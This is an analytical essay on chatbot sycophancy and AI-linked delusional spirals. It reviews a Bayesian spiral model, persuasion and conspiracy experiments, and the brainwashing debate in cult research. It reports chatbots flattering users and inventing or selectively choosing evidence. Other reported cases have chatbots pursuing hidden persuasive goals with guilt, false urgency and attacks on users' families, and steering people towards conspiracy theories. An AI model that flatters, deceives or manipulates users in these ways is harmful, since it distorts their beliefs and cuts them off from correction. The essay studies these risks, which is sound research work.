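That version was the default for only about four days, so it can't explain crisis cases that lasted weeks or months. The version that replaced it dated from late March and may matter more. Lopez's surge of "awakened" chatbots began around then, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-5, which was less validating, became the default in August.

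### Twelve agreeable replies

The update shows how a company can make a chatbot sycophantic, but not how sycophancy changes a person's beliefs. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of that change. Their imaginary user is a Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs by the rules of probability. She is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the model they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

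1. The user voices an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The bot sees two new pieces of evidence, such as two of the day's headlines.
3. The bot reports one of them. An impartial bot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary.
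4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

A headline is alarming with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. Each alarming report therefore multiplies the user's odds that they are dangerous by:

(3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5

A reassuring report divides the odds by the same amount, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Starting from even odds, her belief grows like this:

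| Alarming reports minus reassuring ones | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 96% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

No single reply is strong evidence, but twelve raise her confidence past 99%, the level at which Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral. The model also reproduces the cycle Østergaard described, because the more worried she becomes, the more often she voices the worry and hears it supported.

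The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from a bot that never flatters to one that always does. With an impartial bot, spirals were very rare (these settings imply a rate below 1%). The rate was significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached one half when every reply was.

In the other half of those conversations, the user became almost certain of the truth, for equally bad reasons. This bot has no target belief and validates whatever she said last. Because its replies don't depend on the facts, she ends up at a true or false belief by chance. A bot that invented evidence at random, ignoring her opinion, also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every level. False evidence therefore causes some spirals by itself, and more when it is tied to the user's opinion.

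### Truthful bots and suspicious users

An obvious remedy is to stop the bot from inventing things. Chandra and colleagues tried this, and spirals became less common but still rose with sycophancy, because a bot can flatter by choosing which truths to report. Even though vaccines are safe in the model, two headlines in five are alarming, so at least one of the day's two is alarming 64% of the time:

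1 − (3/5 × 3/5) = 0.64

A user who says she is worried will therefore hear a true but alarming headline in 64% of rounds, compared with 40% with an impartial bot. If the bot always flatters and the conversation runs long enough, the paper's settings imply that about 15% of users would reach 99% confidence in the falsehood without hearing a false statement.

Another remedy is to warn the user. In this version she knows that the bot may flatter her but not how often, so she estimates this from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. Above that level, the flattery was so obvious that she stopped trusting the bot. A sycophantic bot that told only the truth was more effective against her than one that invented evidence, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

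These remaining effects are necessarily small. Someone who understands how a source behaves can't often become 99% sure of a falsehood, because she would then be wrong far more than 1% of the time when she felt that sure. Her chance of ever becoming that sure of a falsehood is at most about 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery she considers possible. The much higher result of one half depends on the user's mistaken trust in the bot, so the paper's title makes ideal reasoners sound more vulnerable than they are. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. They also point out that Torres and Brooks both came to suspect flattery and kept spiralling, so real people may discount it less than the model's warned user does.

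### Where the model fits the cases badly

The user in these simulations starts at 50%, but few people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that they are a prophet. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a user who leans towards the truth is less likely to spiral. They don't say how much less likely, but the model's rules imply the following figures when the bot always flatters.

| Starting belief in the falsehood | Chance of reaching 99% |
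|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 26% |
| 31% | 10% |
| 12% | 0.06% |

A doubtful user mostly voices doubt, and the bot agrees with that too. The model therefore explains how a chatbot can strengthen an existing belief much better than it explains how one can create a new belief.

This result depends on the assumption that people voice ideas in proportion to how strongly they believe them. A man who gives an idea only a 5% chance but is preoccupied with it may raise it in every message. Nineteen validating replies would then raise his confidence above 99%, and 29 would do so if he had started at 0.1%. His preoccupation could therefore matter more than his initial confidence.

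In the model, every reply also counts as new, independent evidence. Fifty replies of this strength, slightly fewer than the assurances Brooks received, would multiply the odds by over 600 million, and a second chatbot's doubts would barely have lowered his confidence. Since Gemini did help to change his mind, he can't have been counting each assurance in full. Repetition may have worked on him less by adding evidence than by keeping him thinking about the subject and leaving little time for anyone else's opinion.

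Real chatbots also differ from the model's bot, which responds only to the user's latest opinion and would stop supporting a delusion as soon as the user doubted it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* estimated that, in about a quarter of the chatbot replies it analysed, the chatbot's own earlier messages raised the odds of another delusional message at least sevenfold. A real chatbot might therefore keep defending an idea after the user begins to doubt it, a possibility the model leaves out.

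A later model, in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), has two stable states of opinion, one of them delusional. In that model, sycophancy strengthens the user's starting view only beyond a critical threshold, whereas in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues even a little sycophancy does some harm to a trusting user. If there is a threshold, a moderate cut in sycophancy might prevent most spirals. Neither paper has data from real users that could show which is right.

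Finally, the model represents only beliefs. Its makers note that AI psychosis often involves excessive use and withdrawal from other people, which they don't try to explain. A lonely user might keep talking for the company, whether or not the replies had convinced him of anything. The model also leaves out mood and sleep. Constant praise can make someone elated, and a chatbot that ends each reply with another question can keep him up all night. Losing sleep can trigger mania in people prone to it. In a case like Ms. A's, certainty might be a symptom of the illness rather than the result of many small updates.

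### Experiments that vary the flattery

Researchers can safely test the same mechanism on beliefs that matter less than a delusion. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increasing by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a GPT-5.1 chatbot showed them another sequence meant to help.

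| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chose examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chose examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Had no instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

An ordinary chatbot, which chose its own examples, did about as badly as one told to confirm people's guesses, and people found the rule a fifth as often as they did with random examples. This is good evidence that selective examples can keep people from noticing a mistake. But the ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only 5.4 points. Most of the gap in confidence arose because random examples sharply lowered people's confidence in wrong guesses, so the chatbot's main effect was to keep people from seeing examples that would have corrected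 them.

Some of the comparisons are also weak. The difference between confirming and contradicting examples in how often people found the rule could easily be chance (p = 0.143). In the group that saw random numbers, 16.1% of participants never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group that saw confirming examples, and this may have distorted the gap in confidence. Among people whose chatbot was instructed to praise them, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise.

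*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found a similar pattern among novices solving problems with a chatbot's help. Across 576 before-and-after ratings of belief, the more sycophantic chatbot turned fewer wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than the less sycophantic chatbot did.

An experiment on ordinary decisions points the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first spent about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour, the chatbot should have widened the gap between people with opposite leanings.

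Chatting with the chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without a chat. The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, but the other 38% were apparently enough to narrow the gap. Participants also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the gap would widen.

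When the chatbot was instructed to make participants feel confident in their leaning, the supporting share rose to 77% and the gap no longer narrowed. The difference from having no chat was 0.03 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.34). The extra sycophancy thus cancelled the benefit of the advice but didn't make people more extreme than they would have been alone. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. Consistent with this, the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly.

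This result and the number game suggest that a sycophantic chatbot mostly harms people by failing to correct them. That harm is limited when someone has other sources of correction, and much greater when he has stopped listening to everyone else. But a three-minute chat about a tax bill is weak evidence about someone's belief that he is special. The chatbot also had real information about most of these tasks, and it has none about whether a user has a cosmic mission.

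Personal conflicts are closer to the crisis cases because the user's self-image is at stake. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who had the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who had the other version, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read a single reply about an imagined conflict: 43 to 62% for feeling in the right and 21 to 28% for willingness to make amends. It made no significant difference whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether participants thought a person had written it.

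These experiments had no group that went without advice. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison reply repeated a crowd's judgment that the participant was in the wrong, so part of the difference may come from criticism lowering people's opinion of themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. They found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's side. Cheng and colleagues measured different things, so both results can be right, but the null result is a reason not to attribute the whole effect they found to flattery.

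Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to prolonged use. For three weeks, 1,364 people either talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, and was no higher with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. It should have risen if agreement accumulates as the Bayesian model implies. The sycophantic chatbot also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility (d = 0.01, where d is the difference in standard deviations) or on time spent with other people (d = −0.03).

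Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20). The difference is small, but it fits the idea that the chatbot could weaken other people's influence on its user without making the user more certain.

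The experiment is a fair test of how moderate flattery affects typical users, but a poor test of spirals. The software erased the chat history after every session, so no delusion could build up over a long conversation. Participants discussed habits and relationships, not a world-changing discovery, and nobody talked to the chatbot for hours a night. About a thousand participants used a chatbot, so the experiment would almost certainly have missed an effect confined to one user in 10,000.

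If flattery mostly works by withholding corrections, the simplest remedy is a chatbot that corrects people more, but users tend not to like one. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they found it the most understanding and the easiest to talk to. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective chatbot lower than the standard one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales. But users don't seem to want unlimited flattery. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points out of five.

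These preferences suggest that companies have more to lose commercially by cutting flattery than to gain by adding more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT warned OpenAI's staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

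## Comparing the cases with controlled persuasion experiments

A crisis case can't show what the user would have believed without the chatbot. Because researchers randomly assign who talks to the chatbot, an experiment can show this for a group, though not for any one person in it. Researchers can also give the chatbot a goal and measure how often it succeeds. However, they have to keep the conversations short, and they can't let anyone come to serious harm.

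### Hidden goals in three countries

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues consisted of nine experiments in Britain, the United States and India. Its 10,101 participants each considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement, and rated their view before and after learning more. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of shifting their view in a particular direction. The researchers also told the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, with about half of these participants. They told it not to deceive the rest or invent facts.

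In the policy experiments, a language model checked each reply for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a persuasive goal. Rates were higher in simulated conversations, where a chatbot with a persuasive goal used these tactics in 22.3% of replies and one without such a goal used them in 1.9%. A persuasive goal alone thus seems to lead to some manipulation. The exact rates are uncertain because the checking model correctly classified 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a harder set.

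The table gives odds ratios, so 2 means the odds of the outcome were twice as high with the chatbot as with the cards. The first number in each cell is for the chatbot instructed to manipulate, and the second is for the chatbot given only a goal.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the same view more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
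| Agreed to sign a petition or consult an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Outside health, the chatbot changed beliefs more than it changed actions. Among people who initially opposed the policy position it promoted, 46% switched sides after talking to the chatbot given only a goal, compared with 31% after reading cards. But 15% of the chatbot group gave money to a related cause, compared with 12% of the card group, a difference that could be due to chance. The differences between the groups in consulting a financial adviser and in all the health actions could also be due to chance.

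These ratios understate the chatbot's total influence because the cards were persuasive too. The health cards were especially persuasive, which may be one reason the chatbot looks so weak in that column.

Chatbots instructed to manipulate people gave manipulative replies about policy more than three times as often, but the instructions made no significant difference to any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three topics, they made a significant difference in only 3 of 12 comparisons. These results may not hold for long relationships, since an appeal to guilt could work better from a companion chatbot someone has used for six months than from an unfamiliar one.

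Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired. Participants were less likely to move in the chatbot's direction when it used them, perhaps because it used them on people who were already resisting. Participants were more likely to change their beliefs when the chatbot disparaged other people or raised doubts about the sources around them. Those tactics resemble what some chatbots in the crisis cases wrote about users' families. But these correlations are weak, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of tests.

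### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested false beliefs directly. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, it was allowed to invent evidence. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

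| Chatbot | Average change after arguing for the theory | Average change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fifth company model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other chatbots were about as good at misleading people as at correcting them, unless they were restricted to accurate claims. Even with that restriction, GPT-4o raised belief somewhat by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

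The evidence that a chatbot can deliberately move ordinary people towards a falsehood is much stronger in these experiments than in any crisis case. But the participants already half believed the theory, so the chatbot was usually strengthening an existing belief. The average rise with the first chatbot, from 55 to 68.6, multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If further conversations kept working equally well, going from 50% to 95% would take about five such rises, and going from 0.1% to 95% would take about seventeen.

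One participant moved much further, rating a theory about chemtrails (the idea that aircraft trails contain chemicals for controlling people) at 49 before the conversation and 99 after it, which multiplies the odds by about 100. A second conversation, in which a chatbot corrected the false claims, brought the rating down to 10. The participant plainly didn't have a delusion, despite the rating of 99, because the belief weakened so much in one sitting.

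The corrections also worked on average. In the first experiment, they reduced belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. But the conditions for correction were close to ideal. Participants were corrected within minutes, after a notice that the chatbot might have lied, and the correcting chatbot could read the whole conversation and the first chatbot's secret instructions. A worried relative has none of these advantages. Because the correction came so quickly, we also don't know how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

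Here too, behaviour did not always change along with belief. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. They became much less willing to post in favour of a theory after a chatbot argued against it, but arguments for a theory had little effect, even from Claude and Grok, which had raised belief by more than 20 points.

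Costello and colleagues also estimated how widely people differed. The gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter. Beliefs shifted more among people who trusted AI and less among frequent AI users. The smaller shifts among frequent users seem to conflict with the crisis cases among heavy users, but using AI often is different from spending whole nights on a single idea.

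### Politics, professional persuaders and real money

The largest persuasion experiments are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued about 707 issues with 76,977 British adults, for nine minutes on average. A typical version moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who started out opposed.

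Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Lin and colleagues also found in 2025 that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

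Facts can't fully explain the crisis cases, since there are no facts about a user's secret mission. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well a chatbot persuades when it has little information. In its experiments, a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. It reduced belief by about 7 points in each case compared with a chat about something else. In the Trump experiment, where almost nothing was public about the gunman's motives, the chatbot relied less on evidence than in debates about older theories, and more on urging caution and asking questions. A chatbot can therefore change minds without many facts, though probably less than it could with them.

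Several teams have also compared models with people. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that models could be more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then included expert persuaders in the comparison. AI moved political opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters.

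The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

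All these persuaders were strangers to the people they were persuading, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts. In a crisis case, the user may have come to trust the chatbot itself, which might make it more persuasive than any of these experiments suggest.

The same team tested whether AI could get people to give away real money. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points. But the versions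 of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. A chatbot's effect on opinions is therefore a poor guide to its effect on actions, even small ones.

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months. But these people had each talked to the chatbot only once or a few times. If more than a third of the effect lasts a month, fading alone wouldn't stop it from building up in someone who talks to a chatbot every day. It is not yet known whether the effects of repeated conversations do add up.

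### Warnings on the screen

Torres and Brooks both grew suspicious and carried on, but an experiment from October 2026 gives more hope that warnings can help. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For example, someone who asked about managing money might get a chatbot that pushed him towards risky decisions. About half the participants saw warnings, which began after the third reply. The warnings highlighted manipulative phrases, explained how they worked and named the hidden motive.

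Participants who received no warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those who were warned, a reduction of 78%. Warned participants also rated the chatbot as less ethical and its advice as more biased, although 40.5% of their messages still showed no resistance.

These warnings were unrealistically good because the software got the chatbot's tactic from a plan the chatbot recorded before each reply. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human readers. A manipulative AI wouldn't provide its plans, and an ordinary sycophantic chatbot has no hidden motive for a warning to identify.

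The participants also had little reason to defend the chatbot, since they had seen only three of its replies and lost nothing by deciding it was dishonest. A man who has told his wife and his employer that a chatbot helped him make a great discovery would have to admit a humiliating mistake to reach the same conclusion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that warnings can protect people who are seeking advice, but it only weakly suggests that they would help someone already in a spiral.

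### Where the experiments and the cases differ

| | Experiments | Crisis cases |
|---|---|---|
| Length of exposure | Usually 5 to 15 minutes | Usually weeks or months |
| Who chooses the topic | The researchers, or the participant within set limits | The user, with the chatbot adding themes |
| The model's goal | To move the person towards a set position | Usually none that anyone has identified |
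| Stakes | A rating, a signature or about a pound | Health, work, marriage or life |
| Who takes part | Paid volunteers who pass attention checks | Users who selected themselves and came to harm |
| Ethical limits | Consent, limited deception and a debriefing | No researcher to step in |
| What gets measured | Small changes in everyone | Severe outcomes in the people who had them |

People in the crisis cases had far more exposure to chatbots than participants in the controlled experiments. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm. Among the 64 that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. That includes any harmless use beforehand, so it overstates the length of the crisis (Brooks's lasted about three weeks). Message counts are a better comparison. The 19 users in *The Dynamics of Delusion* sent about 181,000 messages, an average of roughly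 9,500 each, while participants in the conspiracy experiments sent four or five.

Most of these differences suggest that experiments understate what a chatbot can do to some people. Longer exposure, a topic that matters deeply to the person and having no one to correct the chatbot could all strengthen its influence. The effect of high stakes is harder to judge. They should make people more careful, and someone who would readily move a slider to 99 might still refuse to give up his medication. But once he has acted on a belief and lost a great deal, that loss may make the belief harder to abandon.

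The main difference in the other direction is that the chatbots in these experiments were trying to persuade people of something and usually met some resistance. In the crisis cases, chatbots mostly went along with whatever the user brought to the conversation, so success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in the other.

Screening also affects how the experiments compare with the cases. Costello and colleagues excluded anyone who was nearly certain that a theory was true or false. That made their comparison fairer, but it removed the people closest to a fixed belief and those in whom a new belief would be most surprising. Few people will complete an online survey with attention checks during a manic episode, even if the rules don't exclude them.

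### How an average can hide rare extremes

Experiments usually report the average change, which can be the same whether everyone moves a little or a few people move a lot. These invented results for 10,000 people show the problem.

| What happens | Average change |
|---|---|
| Everyone moves 10 points | 10 points |
| 2,000 people move 50 points and the rest don't move | 10 points |
| 100 people move 90 points and the rest don't move | 0.9 points |
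| One person moves 90 points and the rest don't move | 0.009 points |

An experiment the size of the warnings study can measure the difference between its two groups to within about 4 points. If the researchers looked only at averages, they would therefore miss even the third pattern, in which one person in a hundred goes from disbelief to near certainty.

The spread of the results can help, but it is easy to misread. In the warnings study, the changes had a standard deviation of 25.0 points in the group without warnings. If they followed a bell curve, about 16% of that group moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's position, and 27% moved away from it. This doesn't show that the 16% were highly susceptible, because the standard deviation was almost as large with warnings (22.6), when the average effect was small. Much of the spread probably comes from people using the scale inconsistently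 or changing their minds for other reasons.

The conspiracy experiments give a direct count of large changes. In the first one, 7% of people moved at least 40 points toward the theory when the chatbot argued for it, and 16% moved at least that far away when it argued against it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes. However, the scale could explain some of the gap. People started at 55 on average, and anyone who started above 60 had no room to rise 40 points, while only those who started below 40 had too little room to fall that far.

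Very rare effects raise a further problem, which is that an experiment may not include anyone who has them. If an effect strikes 1 person in 10,000, the chance that at least one of *n* participants will have it is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

| Participants who talk to the chatbot | Expected number affected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (the group without warnings) | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 6,812 (both chatbot groups in the DeepMind study) | 0.7 | 49% |
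| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |

Even these chances are too high, because the rate of 1 in 10,000 matches Scott Alexander's loose estimate for a whole year, and the risk from one ten-minute conversation must be far lower. The lack of reported psychotic episodes in these experiments is therefore almost no evidence that chatbots can't cause one.

Finding one affected participant wouldn't show that the chatbot caused the illness, because some participants would become ill anyway. Suppose that 3 people in 10,000 develop delusions in a year without a chatbot and 4 in 10,000 do so with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to follow about 550,000 people in each group for a year. No persuasion experiment has come close to that combination of size and duration.

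Equally, extreme cases are no guide to the average, since a chatbot could wreck one life in 10,000 and leave everyone else's opinions alone.

### Joining the two kinds of evidence

Experiments can show that a chatbot caused a change, how large the change was on average, and whether a particular feature, such as a goal or a warning, made a difference. They are also the best evidence that a model can move people in a direction someone else chose. The cases can show that some people took drastic action during long conversations that no ethics committee would allow in an experiment. They can also reveal patterns nobody thought to test, such as a chatbot advising a user not to confide in his mother, but they can't show how often long conversations like these lead to harm.

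A longer trial could combine some of these strengths if it reduced people's exposure to flattery. Researchers could recruit people who already use a chatbot for several hours a day and give half of them a version that questions unlikely claims. The others would keep their usual chatbot, so nobody would face a greater risk than before. Both versions would have to remember earlier conversations, unlike the chatbots in the three-week experiment on flattery.

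At the start, participants would name the ideas they discussed most, then rate every week how likely these were to be true. The researchers would also record participants' sleep and time with other people, and ask a friend or relative what had changed. Independent clinicians would need the power to withdraw anyone who was becoming ill.

Such a trial would be far too small to measure psychosis, but it could measure over-valued ideas, which are probably more common. If 7% of people using the usual chatbot moved at least 40 points towards an unlikely belief, and the other version halved that share, a trial with about 630 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

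A second trial could test whether deliberate persuasion builds up over time. Participants would agree in advance that their chatbot might have a harmless hidden goal, such as making them prefer one of two similar charities. Some chatbots would pursue it in one conversation and others over three months. With about 400 people in each group, the researchers could probably detect a difference of 5 points if answers varied about as much as in the warnings study. They could also offer everyone a chance to donate at the end, and again some months later.

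Neither trial would reach everyone of interest. People who hide their chatbot use from their families are unlikely to agree to weekly questions about it, and those losing touch with reality may drop out when their answers matter most. The researchers would have to follow up with dropouts as carefully as with the people who stayed.

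## Comparing the cases with cults and coercive control

No persuasion experiment has yet lasted for months, but religious groups, abusive partners and deluded relatives have changed people's beliefs and lives over much longer periods. Researchers have studied all three, and they argued for decades about whether one person can make another believe something against their will.

### The dispute over brainwashing

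The word "brainwashing" reached Western readers in 1951, in a journalist's book about Communist China. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, gave a more careful account of the Chinese authorities' methods and listed eight features of places that practise thought reform. The most basic is control of communication, including what people hear from outside. Others are a demand for moral purity, compulsory confession, a doctrine that claims scientific certainty, and stock phrases that cut off argument. Leaders also stage events so that they seem spontaneous, put doctrine above personal experience, and decide who deserves to exist.

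The psychologist Margaret Singer applied similar ideas to American religious groups, and testified in lawsuits involving their former members. She described six conditions in *The process of brainwashing*. The group hides its plan to change recruits, controls their time and surroundings, and makes them feel powerless and dependent. It suppresses their old behaviour, instils new behaviour, and allows no criticism of its ideas. Singer thought imprisonment and violence were unnecessary and even counterproductive. The process was meant to produce "a deployable agent of the organization", so her theory is the closest older parallel to the fear that an AI could recruit people.

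Singer conceded that these programmes don't work on everyone or change people permanently. In one of her examples, a young man at a group's lecture took off his shoes, lowered his voice and kept his questions to himself because everyone else did, but he said no when the group invited him back.

Her best-known critics included Dick Anthony, Thomas Robbins and James Richardson. Anthony and Robbins argued that people who spoke of brainwashing were treating an unpopular religious choice as a medical problem. Richardson argued that many converts were actively looking for a new way of life. According to *Brainwashing in Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force (RPF)*, the critics accepted the term only where a group locked people up and physically mistreated them. A chatbot can do neither, so it can't brainwash anyone by that standard.

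The American Psychological Association asked a task force under Singer to examine the question. In December 1986, Thomas told its members in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* that the board overseeing their work mostly thought the draft was good. The following May, the same board rejected the report for lacking scientific rigour and an even-handed approach (American Psychological Association, 1987). One outside reviewer wrote that the word "brainwashing" explained nothing. Another, Jeffrey Fisher, complained that the report relied on flawed studies, anecdotes and self-selected cases, and that what gets into the press is probably atypical. Much of the evidence about chatbots has the same weaknesses.

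Some opponents of the theory later cited the memo as proof that the association had declared brainwashing unscientific. Amitrani and Di Marzio spent two months tracking down a copy and report in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association* (2000) that it says instead that the board lacked enough information to take a position. At least one copy used in a legal case was missing the end of the text.

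The association had been just as indecisive in court. In February 1987, it argued in a joint legal brief that scientists did not accept the theory of coercive persuasion, but it withdrew from the brief in March. Fowler and Bigg (1989) report that the association told the court it was not endorsing the opposite view either.

### A thousand workshop guests

The British sociologist Eileen Barker tested the claim that such techniques are irresistible. She studied the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies and accused of brainwashing recruits. She lived in its centres, interviewed members for eight hours or more, and followed over a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop near London in 1979. The Spectator's review of her findings (1984) reported that the hosts never left guests alone and showered them with compliments.

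Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that about 90% of the guests resisted, and that most of those who joined left by their own choice within two years. The Spectator reported that 10% of guests joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. An American study of 104 potential converts had similar results.

Since all the guests went through much the same programme, the technique alone can't explain why one in ten joined and the rest didn't. The guests' own characteristics matter as much as the persuader's methods. The workshops may still have had an effect, but attendance wasn't randomly assigned, so the study can't show how many of the 100 guests would have joined after only reading a leaflet.

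The success rate also depends on who is counted. Barker's guests had already accepted an invitation, which most people who met a member in the street presumably did not. If one person in a hundred accepted (an invented figure), the church kept only 1 in 2,500 of the people it approached. Scott Alexander's loose estimate of 1 in 10,000 for AI psychosis is lowered in the same way, because it includes people who use chatbots only for recipes or not at all. If all the cases came from the 1% who confide in a chatbot for hours, the yearly rate among them would be 1 in 100, which is much closer to the workshop's rate.

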